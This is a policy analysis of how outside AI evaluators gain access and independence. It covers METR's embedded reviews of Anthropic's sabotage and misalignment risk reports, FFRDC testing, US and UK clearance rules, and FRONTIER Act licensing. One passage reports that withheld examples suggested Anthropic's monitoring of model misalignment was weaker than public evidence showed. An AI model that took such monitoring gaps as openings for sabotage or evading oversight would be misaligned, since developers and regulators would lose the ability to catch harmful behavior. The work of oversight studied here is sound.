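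In October, METR published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI, where one METR employee and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research also spent three weeks and found new vulnerabilities. Tests of this kind need access to internal systems, which the companies gave the evaluators and an agency could not have given.

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's own risk reports. The Frontier Model Forum calls this kind of work confirmatory, meaning that the reviewer examines whether the developer's tests support its conclusions, whereas a "robustness" assessment applies independent methods. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts, internal documents, written answers and interviews. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR also assessed the cuts Anthropic planned for the public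 version. This gives readers some protection, because someone outside the company has seen the missing passages and can object if they matter.

Those passages can change a reviewer's conclusions. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, from October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

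The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but did neither. The reviewers made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments.

METR's November work had nominally better terms. METR now has company equipment, a workspace at Anthropic and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment staff, according to EconoTimes. Anthropic has no veto, but it can require cuts within categories set in advance, and it decides what falls into them. It cut most of METR's key evidence from the November report on how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some of the redactions were hard to describe. Wider access had brought METR closer to the material that Anthropic most wanted to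 keep from competitors.

A related review found another gap between the public and private evidence. In its public report, issued in August, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary, the private version was less certain, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic considered a higher figure plausible but thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one leading indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

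Sharing records with an outsider can also help the developer find its own mistakes. Anthropic's first search for cybersecurity incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed some that involved internet access. Anthropic found these in August while preparing transcripts for METR, and they contained the fourth incident. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as severe.

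Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. The two roles are more alike in their desk space and daily access than in their legal position. Bank examiners work for regulators that can demand records and impose penalties, while METR's access depends on an agreement with the company it assesses. Anthropic aims to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

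An evaluator can strengthen its position by dealing with several developers at once. In METR's earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies received notice of the draft but had no right to approve it, and any of them could withdraw without METR announcing it. That confidentiality probably made companies more willing to join, but it also means readers of such a report can't know whether a developer withdrew because it disliked the findings.

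### The proposal to use government-funded research centers

In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists, a US science policy nonprofit, proposed that FFRDCs assess models for the government. Its memo by Mingyan (Iris) Liu, *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), concerns the classified cyber benchmark under Executive Order 14409. The NSA helps set the benchmark and its director decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch an error. A mistaken decision could delay a harmless model or allow a dangerous one to be released without the planned precautions. Participation is voluntary, so developers may stay away if they cannot tell whether the NSA treats them consistently.

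The memo names four centers that could do the testing: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have cleared staff, secure buildings and contracts with the agencies involved.

The full text of the memo, also carried in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), sets out the process:

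1. A developer volunteers a model, and the Defense Department assigns the job to a center.
2. The developer gives the center access to the model under confidentiality and security terms.
3. The center tests the model in an isolated environment and keeps full logs.
4. The center sends its sponsoring agency a classified report, stating for each standard whether the model exceeds the threshold, does not exceed it or is undetermined.
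5. The NSA's director considers the report and makes the final decision.

The memo gives a rough cost of $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million a year after that, with 15 to 30 evaluations a year expected at first. The work would need an estimated 38 to 58 staff-years annually, less than 1% of the 6,053 that Congress currently allows the Defense Department to buy from such centers. The estimates are tentative because the department does not publish how it divides those staff-years among centers.

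#### Are the centers independent?

The case for FFRDCs' independence is that government sponsors fund them and their agreements limit outside work, so a developer can't reward a center for a favorable result. This addresses a common complaint about AI testing. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims still depend entirely on tests that companies run themselves or on assessors that companies choose.

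But the same arrangement makes the centers dependent on the government. All four work for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, and the NSA sponsors the center at the Institute for Defense Analyses. If that center tested a model, the NSA would be both its sponsor and the agency making the final decision. Sponsoring agreements can last for years, so one unwelcome report would be unlikely to end a center's funding, but a center that repeatedly embarrassed its sponsor might not get the next assignment.

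The memo accepts that the centers "are not perfectly insulated." It acknowledges that GAO has raised concerns about weak oversight, noncompetitive contracts and centers expanding beyond their missions, but treats these as problems of governance and cost that don't much affect technical quality. This answer is reasonable if the aim is to catch technical errors. Specialists who did not write the benchmark could spot a faulty test, and their logs would make it harder for the NSA to ignore a result without explanation.

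It does less to reassure people who distrust the government's motives. Suppose a developer is also a major military supplier, and officials want its model released quickly. The center's classified report would go to officials, and the proposal doesn't require anyone to publish even a summary, so outsiders would not know whether the NSA had followed the center's advice. Assigning the work to a center that the NSA does not sponsor would help, as would sending Congress a record of any case in which the director disagreed with the assessor.

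The memo's main precedent, FedRAMP, is also imperfect. In this federal program for approving cloud services, outside assessors examine a service and an agency official decides whether to accept the risk, which supports separating the assessment from the decision. However, cloud providers normally hire and pay their own assessors, which is the financial tie the memo's proposal is meant to avoid.

A separate proposal, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, would create a new FFRDC under the Commerce Department to evaluate models and develop benchmarks. The evaluators would then be outside the Defense Department but would still rely on one government sponsor.

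Neither plan gives donor-funded evaluators much of a role. According to the October memo, agencies are unlikely to hand any of the classified process to "public-facing organizations," and the Commerce Department's existing center probably lacks the staff to test enough models within the 30-day limit. An evaluator such as METR could still offer test designs to an FFRDC, but it would need a clearance to see how the FFRDC used them.

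#### Published criteria for trusted partners

The memo also discusses the "trusted partners" that get early access to covered models. The executive order does not define who qualifies. This could favor firms that already have connections in government or among developers. A precedent is the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) set up in 2021. Its first members were mostly large cloud and security companies, and CISA's advisory committee later urged it to explain how others could join.

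The memo would have NIST consult the NSA and CISA, take public comments and publish criteria such as these:

- The organization has made a significant contribution to a critical infrastructure sector and can explain what it would use the model for.
- It can protect its access to the model.
- Any commercial advantage it gains is matched by a benefit to infrastructure security.
- It logs its use of the model and accepts responsibility for oversight.

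An applicant could have a commercial relationship with the developer, but could not be chosen because of that relationship. The government would also review partners periodically. Drafting the criteria would cost an estimated $2.5 million, and updating them less than $1 million a year.

The example evaluator could probably meet the security and logging criteria. It would have more trouble with the infrastructure criterion, since most evaluators test models and do not defend power grids or hospitals. It could argue that its tests help infrastructure operators decide whether a model is safe to use. A separate category for independent evaluators would be clearer, but the memo does not propose one.

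### Why a foreign evaluator cannot hold a US facility clearance

The NISPOM rule limits facility clearances to organizations formed and located in the United States or its territories, because a clearance depends on the US government's power over the organization that holds it. The organization signs a security agreement, lets inspectors in and answers to US courts if it breaks the rules. DCSA can't enforce those duties in the same way against a company formed under British law with an office in London.

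Apollo Research, the most prominent case, does not state its legal form in its advice to US defense and intelligence agencies, so an agency that wanted to hire it would have to ask which entity would sign the contract, where it is registered and who owns it. A company registered in Britain could use only the British clearance system. A US subsidiary of a British parent could apply for a US clearance but would be foreign-owned. If the parent were American and the London office were its subsidiary, DCSA would look at the parent's investors and directors, and at how much the two offices shared.

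### How governments recognize each other's clearances

The United States can give classified information to a foreign company through the company's own government. It has signed general security agreements with many allies, including one with the UK in 1961, under which each side promises to protect the other's secrets to a comparable standard. Suppose a US agency wanted a British evaluator to run a Secret test:

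1. The agency would obtain a decision that the information could go to the UK. Material marked as closed to foreigners would be excluded.
2. The US side would ask the British government to confirm that the company and its staff held suitable clearances.
3. The information would travel through channels that both governments had approved.
4. The company would protect it under British rules, with British officials responsible for inspections.

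Under this arrangement, the clearance remains a British one that allows access to information the United States has agreed to release but gives the company no general right to compete for classified American work. Nuclear weapon data is harder to share because the Atomic Energy Act requires a separate agreement. The UK has had one since 1958, but it mainly serves the two governments' own weapons programs, so a private AI evaluator should not count on using it.

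The US agency would also need a reason to go to this trouble. It may have several cleared American contractors available and only weeks to test a model. A British evaluator's best chance is probably a project that the two governments are already running together.

### How the UK clears organizations

In Britain, an organization that holds information classified Secret or above on its own premises generally needs a Facility Security Clearance, formerly called List X status. As in the United States, a government body or an existing contractor has to sponsor the organization for particular work. For defense suppliers, the Ministry of Defence then examines the company's ownership, leaders and site security. It expects a board member to be responsible for security and a security controller to manage it day to day, both normally British nationals.

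The British facility clearance is tied to premises, while the American one covers the organization. If an evaluator's staff worked only at a government site, they might need personal vetting, but the evaluator's own office might not need a clearance. This could suit a small group that helped the UK's AI Security Institute with classified tests.

British vetting rules are also less strict about nationality. The Security Check, the usual level for regular access to Secret material, normally requires about five years' residence in the UK, and Developed Vetting, for frequent access to Top Secret material, normally requires ten. Foreign citizens can pass either, although some posts and information are open only to British nationals. A Dutch researcher who had lived in London for six years might therefore qualify for Secret work in Britain, but would ordinarily have to become a US citizen first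 to do such work in the United States.

The AI Security Institute is a natural sponsor for a British evaluator because American developers already let it test their models, including Claude Mythos 5 in July 2026. US policy could narrow this route. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that the unpublished American framework leaves it unclear whether developers may share covered models with foreign governments. If they can't, a British evaluator could have no model to test even with every necessary British clearance.

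### What a US subsidiary would need

A foreign evaluator that wants regular classified work from US agencies can set up an American subsidiary. British ownership alone does not rule this out, since BAE Systems, Inc., the US arm of the British defense company, has worked for years under a special security agreement. For an evaluator with a few dozen staff, the main difficulty is the amount of organizational structure the work requires.

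The subsidiary would first need a US sponsor and would have to meet the same conditions as any other applicant, including having a cleared US citizen as its senior management official. Under the agreement, government-approved outside directors must outnumber the parent's representatives on the board. If the London parent wanted two seats, the board would need at least three outside directors. Including the chief executive, the board would have at least six members, while the subsidiary might employ only 12 people.

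The outside directors and the cleared executives on the board would form a government security committee to oversee classified and export-controlled work. The subsidiary would write plans for controlling technology, monitoring electronic communications with the parent, sharing services and keeping its offices separate from the parent's. It would report to DCSA on its compliance every year and meet with officials to review it.

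Unlike most other foreign-owned companies, an evaluator with a British parent may not need a national interest determination, the extra approval for the most sensitive information. Section 842 of the 2019 defense authorization act removed this requirement for certain companies whose foreign parents are all in countries that US law counts as part of the American defense industrial base, including the UK, Canada and Australia. The evaluator should confirm with DCSA that its whole chain of ownership qualifies, since one intermediate company in a country outside this group could disqualify it.

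The subsidiary would also need enough expertise to run the tests and interpret the results itself. A subsidiary with only a sales office and a security officer could not do this, even with a clearance. The London parent could send test designs and software, subject to British export controls, but it could not see the classified results or help interpret them. Apollo's specialists on scheming could not join a call about a suspicious transcript unless the US government had approved its release to them.

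## Which evaluators qualify under clearance rules and under proposed licensing laws

AI evaluators may in future need a federal license as well as a facility clearance. The proposed FRONTIER Act would require the largest AI developers to hire independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are outside assessors with such a license. Congress has not passed the act, so no evaluator holds an IVO license today. Officials deciding on a license would look for money and leaders from the AI industry, rather than the foreign money and leaders that matter for a clearance.

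### What the FRONTIER Act would have assessors do

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in July 2026 as H.R. 9925. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to license IVOs and write the rules for them. Developers would face two kinds of outside review, only one of which would require a licensed reviewer.

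The unlicensed kind is a yearly compliance audit of whether a developer follows its own published framework for managing catastrophic risks. It would apply to companies that, over three years, took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The auditor would need technical competence, and neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other. The developer also could not make payment depend on the audit's result.

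An IVO would judge whether the framework and the safeguards meet the bill's standard, which requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means the risk that the model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the three years would have to hire an IVO, and they would also need the compliance audit.

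The developer would have to give the IVO unredacted records and access to its staff and systems. The IVO would report to the under secretary and the developer simultaneously, at least every six months. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model. Evaluators such as METR currently have no official with that power to report to.

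### Proving independence from the AI industry

A license applicant would submit a plan describing its testing methods, how it would get a developer to fix problems, and how it would keep up with new technology. The plan would also list its subcontractors and its staff's technical qualifications. Before granting a license, the under secretary would have to find that the plan is adequate and that the applicant "has demonstrated its independence from the artificial intelligence industry."

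The regulations would require IVOs to report their funding sources and how they earn revenue, and to audit their staff and leaders for independence from the industry. Many evaluators hire from AI companies, and these hires may still own shares in their former employers, so the audit could be as much work for a small nonprofit as listing its donors.

The under secretary would have to revoke an IVO's license if a material change compromised its independence, so an IVO could lose its license by taking on a large new donor. Other grounds for revocation include a misleading plan, obsolete methods and approval of a model that turns out to be inadequately safeguarded. In the last case, an IVO could keep its license by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer had failed to make it.

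The bill defines neither "independence" nor "artificial intelligence industry." The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a technology policy think tank, supports the bill. FAI's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* describes the standard more narrowly than the bill does, as independence from "the client being assessed." For example, Anthropic invested in the start-up Goodfire in 2025. Goodfire could seek a license to assess OpenAI but not Anthropic under FAI's reading, while the bill's wording might disqualify it from assessing anyone.

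The wider reading would also need exceptions. Developers would hire the IVOs, so every working IVO would presumably earn fees from the industry. Almost any American endowment also owns a little of Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta through index funds. The regulations would have to specify which ties are too small or too ordinary to matter. One model is the Securities and Exchange Commission's rule for financial auditors, which bars any direct investment in a client but bars indirect investments only if they are material.

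### Subcontractors and security protocols

A small nonprofit might take part as a subcontractor without its own license. An IVO could subcontract parts of an assessment to an organization with specialized expertise but would remain responsible for the whole assessment. For example, a consulting firm with an IVO license could hire SecureBio for the biological part. The subcontractor would have to meet the same requirements on conflicts of interest, confidentiality and technical qualifications for its share of the work, so an evaluator with disqualifying industry ties could not avoid the independence test by subcontracting.

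The bill would let developers impose security protocols on both kinds of reviewer, but on different grounds. Protocols for a compliance auditor could be justified by trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety, and could include limits on note-taking or a requirement to read documents on the developer's premises. Protocols for an IVO must be reasonable and "narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information," with no mention of national security.

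This difference could matter to evaluators with foreign staff. A developer that wanted only US citizens to see its systems could cite national security to a compliance auditor. It would have a weaker case with an IVO, because it would need to explain why a Dutch researcher endangers trade secrets more than an American one. If the developer insisted and the restriction materially limited the review, the IVO would have to describe the restriction in its report.

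### No test of citizenship, clearance or foreign ownership

The July text does not require an IVO, its leaders or its staff to be American, to hold a clearance or to be free of foreign ownership or funding. The bill defines an IVO as a licensed organization "operating in interstate or foreign commerce," which does not require it to be based in the United States. Only developers must disclose their ownership, and they do not have to report the owners' nationality. The bill mentions classified material once, to allow a classified annex when the Secretary of Commerce notifies Congress of an emergency order.

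Regulations could still add a foreign-influence test. The under secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules and could draw on several provisions:

- **Funding reports.** An IVO must report where its money comes from, so the rules could ask for each donor's country.
- **Findings before licensing.** The bill introduces the required findings with the word "including," which leaves room for others.
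- **Handling of sensitive information.** The rules must cover the secure processing of reports and trade secrets, and could limit who handles them.
- **A catch-all** for other rules "reasonably necessary" to run the licensing system.

Asking evaluators for their donors' countries would be the easiest of these to defend. An outright ban on foreign funding could be challenged, because the bill ties its funding and conflict-of-interest rules to independence from the AI industry. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, calls the rulemaking authority "narrow." The under secretary would also have to publish a proposed rule and take comments, so evaluators could object.

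Under the emergency powers, an order suspending a dangerous model may apply to "particular persons or categories of persons." The Secretary could perhaps also use that wording to keep foreign nationals away from a model, a restriction the Commerce Department imposed on two Anthropic models in June 2026. Such an order would require an imminent catastrophic risk and could not serve as a standing rule about who may be an IVO.

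### Related bills and the Illinois law

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June, U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). The draft used the same test of independence from the AI industry, and its licensing criteria did not mention foreign ties. It differed in other ways that matter to evaluators:

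- The director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have issued the licenses.
- An IVO would have done the compliance audit as well as the wider assessment, for every developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. That would probably have meant more clients for IVOs.
- The director could have added any licensing findings needed to ensure that risks were acceptably low. The July bill dropped this express power, which would have given a foreign-influence test a firmer basis.
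- An IVO could have lost its license when a model it had verified proved unsafe, with no exception for having warned the developer.

The VET AI Act, a milder proposal that Senators John Hickenlooper and Shelley Moore Capito introduced in 2024 and again in 2025, would have NIST write voluntary guidelines for checking AI systems. An advisory committee would recommend qualifications for outside assessors. The bill treats assessors as independent if they share no owners or employees with the company under review and don't depend on it financially. An American donor with shares in a rival developer would therefore be less of a problem under this bill than under the FRONTIER Act.

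The Illinois legislature went further than Congress in the spring by passing SB 315. *A view from DC a bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*, a commentary from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, identifies independent third-party audits as the bill's main distinguishing feature. In July, Trahan's office listed SB 315 among the state statutes that the FRONTIER Act would override.

### What the new Congress means for the bills

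None of the federal bills is likely to become law in its present form. As of September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no action on H.R. 9925 beyond its referral to two House committees. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that month that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not passed both chambers by then will lapse. Sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills under new numbers, perhaps with new wording.

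Democrats will then control both chambers. This probably helps the prospects of mandatory outside assessment, but not those of the July text, because that text limits state laws. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the June draft within hours of its release. Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act. She published a summary on November 19 and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. Evaluators should check the full text for a foreign-ties test before relying on the July wording.

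The revised bill competes with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which its sponsors announced the same day as the revised bill (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) found in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would go furthest by requiring government approval before a developer could release an advanced model.

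Hashim and colleagues also reported that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Developers will therefore choose auditors before Congress settles these questions. Those auditors don't need an IVO license because none exists.

### Foreign ties and industry ties among real funders

A donor who is acceptable under one test can be a problem under the other. A wealthy American with shares in an AI company raises no foreign-influence concern, but the shares might count against an evaluator that applies for an IVO license. If a Norwegian donor made her money in shipping and owns no AI shares, the evaluator would have to list her on the SF-328, but the July bill gives no reason to object to her.

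Some funders' AI investments are public. When Anthropic announced a $124 million funding round in May 2021, it named Jaan Tallinn as lead investor and Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt as participants. Moskovitz and Schmidt had made their fortunes at Facebook and Google, whose parent companies now build frontier models. The announcement does not show what any of the three owns today, so an applicant would have to ask them.

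| Funder | Foreign tie under FOCI rules? | Published tie to the AI industry? |
|---|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz, main source of Coefficient Giving's money | No | Yes, Facebook co-founder and early Anthropic investor |
| Eric Schmidt, co-founder of Schmidt Sciences | No | Yes, former head of Google and early Anthropic investor |
| Jaan Tallinn, main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund | Yes | Yes, led Anthropic's 2021 round |
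| The UK's AI Security Institute | Yes, and a foreign government | No known shareholding, though it tests developers' models |

An evaluator would not automatically lose its license over a tie in the right-hand column. Moskovitz is not an AI company, and a foundation may make grants without consulting the donor about his investments. But an evaluator that got most of its budget from such a donor's money could have trouble proving its independence, particularly if its report on Anthropic might affect the value of the donor's shares.

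The two tests can also conflict. Suppose $6 million of the example evaluator's $20 million comes from an American foundation whose founder owns shares in a developer. To improve its standing with DCSA, the evaluator gives up its $3 million in foreign income, and the same foundation replaces it. The evaluator now has no foreign donors, but the share of its revenue that comes from a foundation whose founder has a stake in the industry has risen from 30% to 45%.

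An evaluator that may want both approvals should therefore record each large donor's nationality and AI holdings, and check both before replacing one donor with another. The safest new donors would be Americans with no significant AI investments, but this excludes some of the largest American donors to AI safety.

Commercial evaluators also have industry ties. Meta bought 49% of Scale AI in 2025. Scale can still build benchmarks with the Commerce Department, but it could not audit Meta's compliance under the July bill and would struggle to show independence from the industry. Accenture's plan to invest alongside Anthropic in evaluation capacity would raise similar questions. Accenture's Irish parent would matter for a facility clearance but not under the July bill.

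### Which evaluators could get which approval

The table compares six kinds of evaluator. "Text" means the wording of a rule or bill supports the answer, and "inference" means the answer is a judgment based on that wording. The middle column uses the July version of the FRONTIER Act. The government has not published criteria for choosing trusted partners under Executive Order 14409.

| Evaluator | Facility clearance | IVO license (proposed) | Trusted partner |
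|---|---|---|---|
| US charity with only domestic money and US-citizen leaders | Possible with a sponsor and cleared leaders (text) | Possible if it proves independence from the AI industry (text) | Unknown |
| The example evaluator | Not with its Dutch chief executive in charge (text); possible after changes (inference) | Foreign ties are no bar (text); its American donors' AI holdings could be (inference) | Unknown |
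| University group | Through the university (inference) | Probably through the university, whose industry grants and endowment could count (inference) | Unknown |
| FFRDC | Possible, and many centers already do classified work (text) | Doubtful, because developers hire IVOs and federal agreements limit a center's outside work (inference) | Unknown |
| US for-profit company | Possible with a sponsor, after mitigation if it is under FOCI (text) | No bar on profit (text); doubtful if a developer owns part of it (inference) | Unknown for evaluators; more likely for infrastructure companies (inference) |
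| Foreign-based body | No (text) | No bar in the bill (text); regulations could add one (inference) | Unknown |

A charity with only domestic money has the clearest path to a clearance, but it could be refused an IVO license if its donors made their money in AI. A foreign-based organization, such as Apollo Research's London office, could not hold a US facility clearance, but the July bill would let it apply for a license. Apollo's commercial monitoring product might be a bigger obstacle to a license than its location if its customers include AI developers.

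Although FFRDCs take little money from developers, they would have difficulty serving as assessors under the bill because it relies on developers to hire their own assessors, and these centers work mainly for their government sponsors. Congress could solve this by letting the Commerce Department assign and pay a center directly, much as the FFRDC proposal for classified cyber tests would have the Defense Department do.

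### Should licensing include a foreign-influence test?

Public debate over the FRONTIER Act has mostly focused on issues other than auditors' foreign ties. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), criticized the act's limits on state laws and its lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations. A September letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026) and signed by groups including the Future of Life Institute and Consumer Reports, asked for mandatory and independent audits but did not mention auditors' foreign ties. The cases for and against a foreign-influence test therefore have to draw on arguments about related questions.

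Most of the case for a foreign-influence rule for IVOs comes from government security officials. The Defense Department plans to extend FOCI review to unclassified contracts because it assumes that a foreign power can do harm through a contractor without access to classified information. An IVO would be an obvious example, since it could learn how a developer protects its model weights and where its safeguards are weakest. A hostile intelligence service would value that information more than many classified documents.

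A foreign government with leverage over an IVO could also press it to raise a false alarm that leads the Secretary of Commerce to suspend an American model, or to stay silent about a real danger. The risk of a lawsuit would do little to deter this, because the bill makes IVOs immune from claims over a catastrophe, except for willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury.

Supporters of a large market for assessors have reason to oppose the test. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, welcomed the bill as a way to build "a competitive marketplace of independent verifiers." Few organizations can assess a frontier model today, and many of their researchers are foreign. A strict test would exclude some of these organizations just as the law created demand for their work. Developers would then have fewer assessors to choose from, and assessors would face less competitive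 pressure to do honest work. The bill would require GAO to report every year on barriers to entering this market, and a test modeled on FOCI would probably be one.

A second objection is that the foreign-influence test could weaken the independence from industry that the license is meant to guarantee. A nonprofit that had to avoid foreign donors would depend more on American ones, and some of the largest in this field have stakes in AI companies (see the funders' table). The test would also be hard to run. DCSA is already behind on its inspections, and the new under secretary would start with no staff experienced in judging foreign influence.

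The objections to copying the FOCI rules in full are strong, but they apply less to a narrower test. The regulations could require IVOs to disclose all significant foreign funding and deny a license only if a government such as China's or Russia's had power over the applicant. The example evaluator could then keep its Norwegian, Canadian and Swiss funders, its foreign director and its Dutch chief executive. This test would not stop an ally from spying, but an IVO could limit that risk by restricting the most sensitive files to a few vetted staff.

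Any citizenship rule for those staff should be in the regulations, because a private developer's preference is not a defense under employment law. If the regulations had no such rule and a developer insisted on a team of only U.S. citizens, the IVO could face a discrimination claim for complying.
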